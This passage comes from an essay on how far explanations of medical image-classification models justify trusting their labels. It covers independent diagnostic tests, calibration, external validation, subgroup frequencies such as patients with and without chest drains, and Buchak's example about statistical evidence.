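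Koskinen objected that such methods do not give researchers everything they need to judge whether a result is valid. Peters answers that developers can test whether the highlighted features matter. They can mask or change those features, add noise to the input, or check whether several explanation methods agree. Masking and changing features are the more convincing tests, since methods that agree may share a flaw. In an earlier reply, Peters traced the disagreement to internalism, the assumption that people must be able to state their reasons to be justified.

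Peters argues persuasively that full transparency is too much to ask, because human experts could not provide it. But each part of the justification given by the neuroradiologist in his example supports something different. Colleagues who can read the scan can check the plaques for themselves, while those who can't have to rely on her training and record. Neither check depends on whether the plaques caused her judgement, though that would matter to someone who wanted to know how well she would read scans from another hospital.

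### What does show that a label is correct

Evidence of whether a prediction is correct for a single patient has to come from that patient. A CT scan can show whether a lung has collapsed, and a biopsy can show whether a lump is cancer. If no such test exists, doctors may have to wait to see how the illness develops.

These tests can also be wrong, as when a biopsy needle misses a tumour, but good ones have much higher likelihood ratios than a plausible explanation probably has. Suppose a test is positive in 95 per cent of patients with a disease and 5 per cent of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 19. If a patient's label had a 30 per cent chance of being true, a positive result raises that to 89 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the plausible explanation in the first row of the table.

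The test must also be independent of the model's label. A radiologist who sees "pneumothorax, 0.94" before writing her report may be influenced by it, so her agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if she had not seen the label. If the hospital later uses her report as ground truth, the model may seem more accurate than it is.

Following one patient can't show whether a risk score was right. If a model gives someone a 20 per cent chance of dying within five years and she dies, the model may still have been correct, because one in five such patients would be expected to die. To check the score, researchers have to follow many patients with similar scores and count how many die within five years.

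A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often the disease is present, so about 90 per cent of films that score about 0.9 should show the disease. If a hospital finds the disease in only 60 of 200 such films, a score of about 0.9 corresponds to a 30 per cent chance of disease there, whatever it meant where the developers trained the model. A model can be badly calibrated and still have an excellent AUROC, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients.

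The other essential test of a model is external validation, which means measuring its performance at hospitals that contributed no training data, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the COVID-19 networks. It can miss shortcuts that also work at the new hospitals, but it measures how often the model's labels are correct at those hospitals. Hospitals have to repeat both tests because patients and equipment change.

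### From the average to one patient

Even a well-tested model gives a doctor only a frequency for a group, and every patient belongs to many groups. Suppose the 1,000 positive labels were all for pneumothorax, and the hospital counts them separately for patients with and without a drain:

| Positive labels | Number | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a drain | 600 | 270 | 45% |
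| Patients without a drain | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |

The overall figure of 30 per cent is correct but misleading for almost everyone. A patient without a drain has a chance of only 7.5 per cent. An explanation of the model can help here, because someone who suspects that the network responds to drains will know to count patients with and without them separately, but the evidence about the patient still comes from the count.

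The hospital could keep dividing patients by age, symptoms or type of X-ray machine, but the groups would soon be too small to give reliable figures. Grote compares this to the difficulty of using the average effect in a trial to choose a treatment for one person.

Even a high probability that something is true of an individual may not be a good reason to believe it. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* discusses an example by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which either Jake or Barbara has stolen your phone. If all you know is that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, the probability that Jake did it is about 91 per cent, but Buchak thinks you should not believe that he did. If men and women were equally likely to steal phones, but a witness who is right 90 per cent of the time says Jake took it, she thinks you could believe it, although the probability would be slightly lower.

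Not everyone accepts this, but the example fits a network that responds to drains. Its score is like the statistic about men, because it depends on a feature the patient shares with many others and would be the same if her lung were healthy. A score that depended on a visible lung edge would be more like the witness's testimony. A faithful explanation could show which kind of score the doctor has, but even a score based on a lung edge can be wrong, just as a witness can be mistaken.
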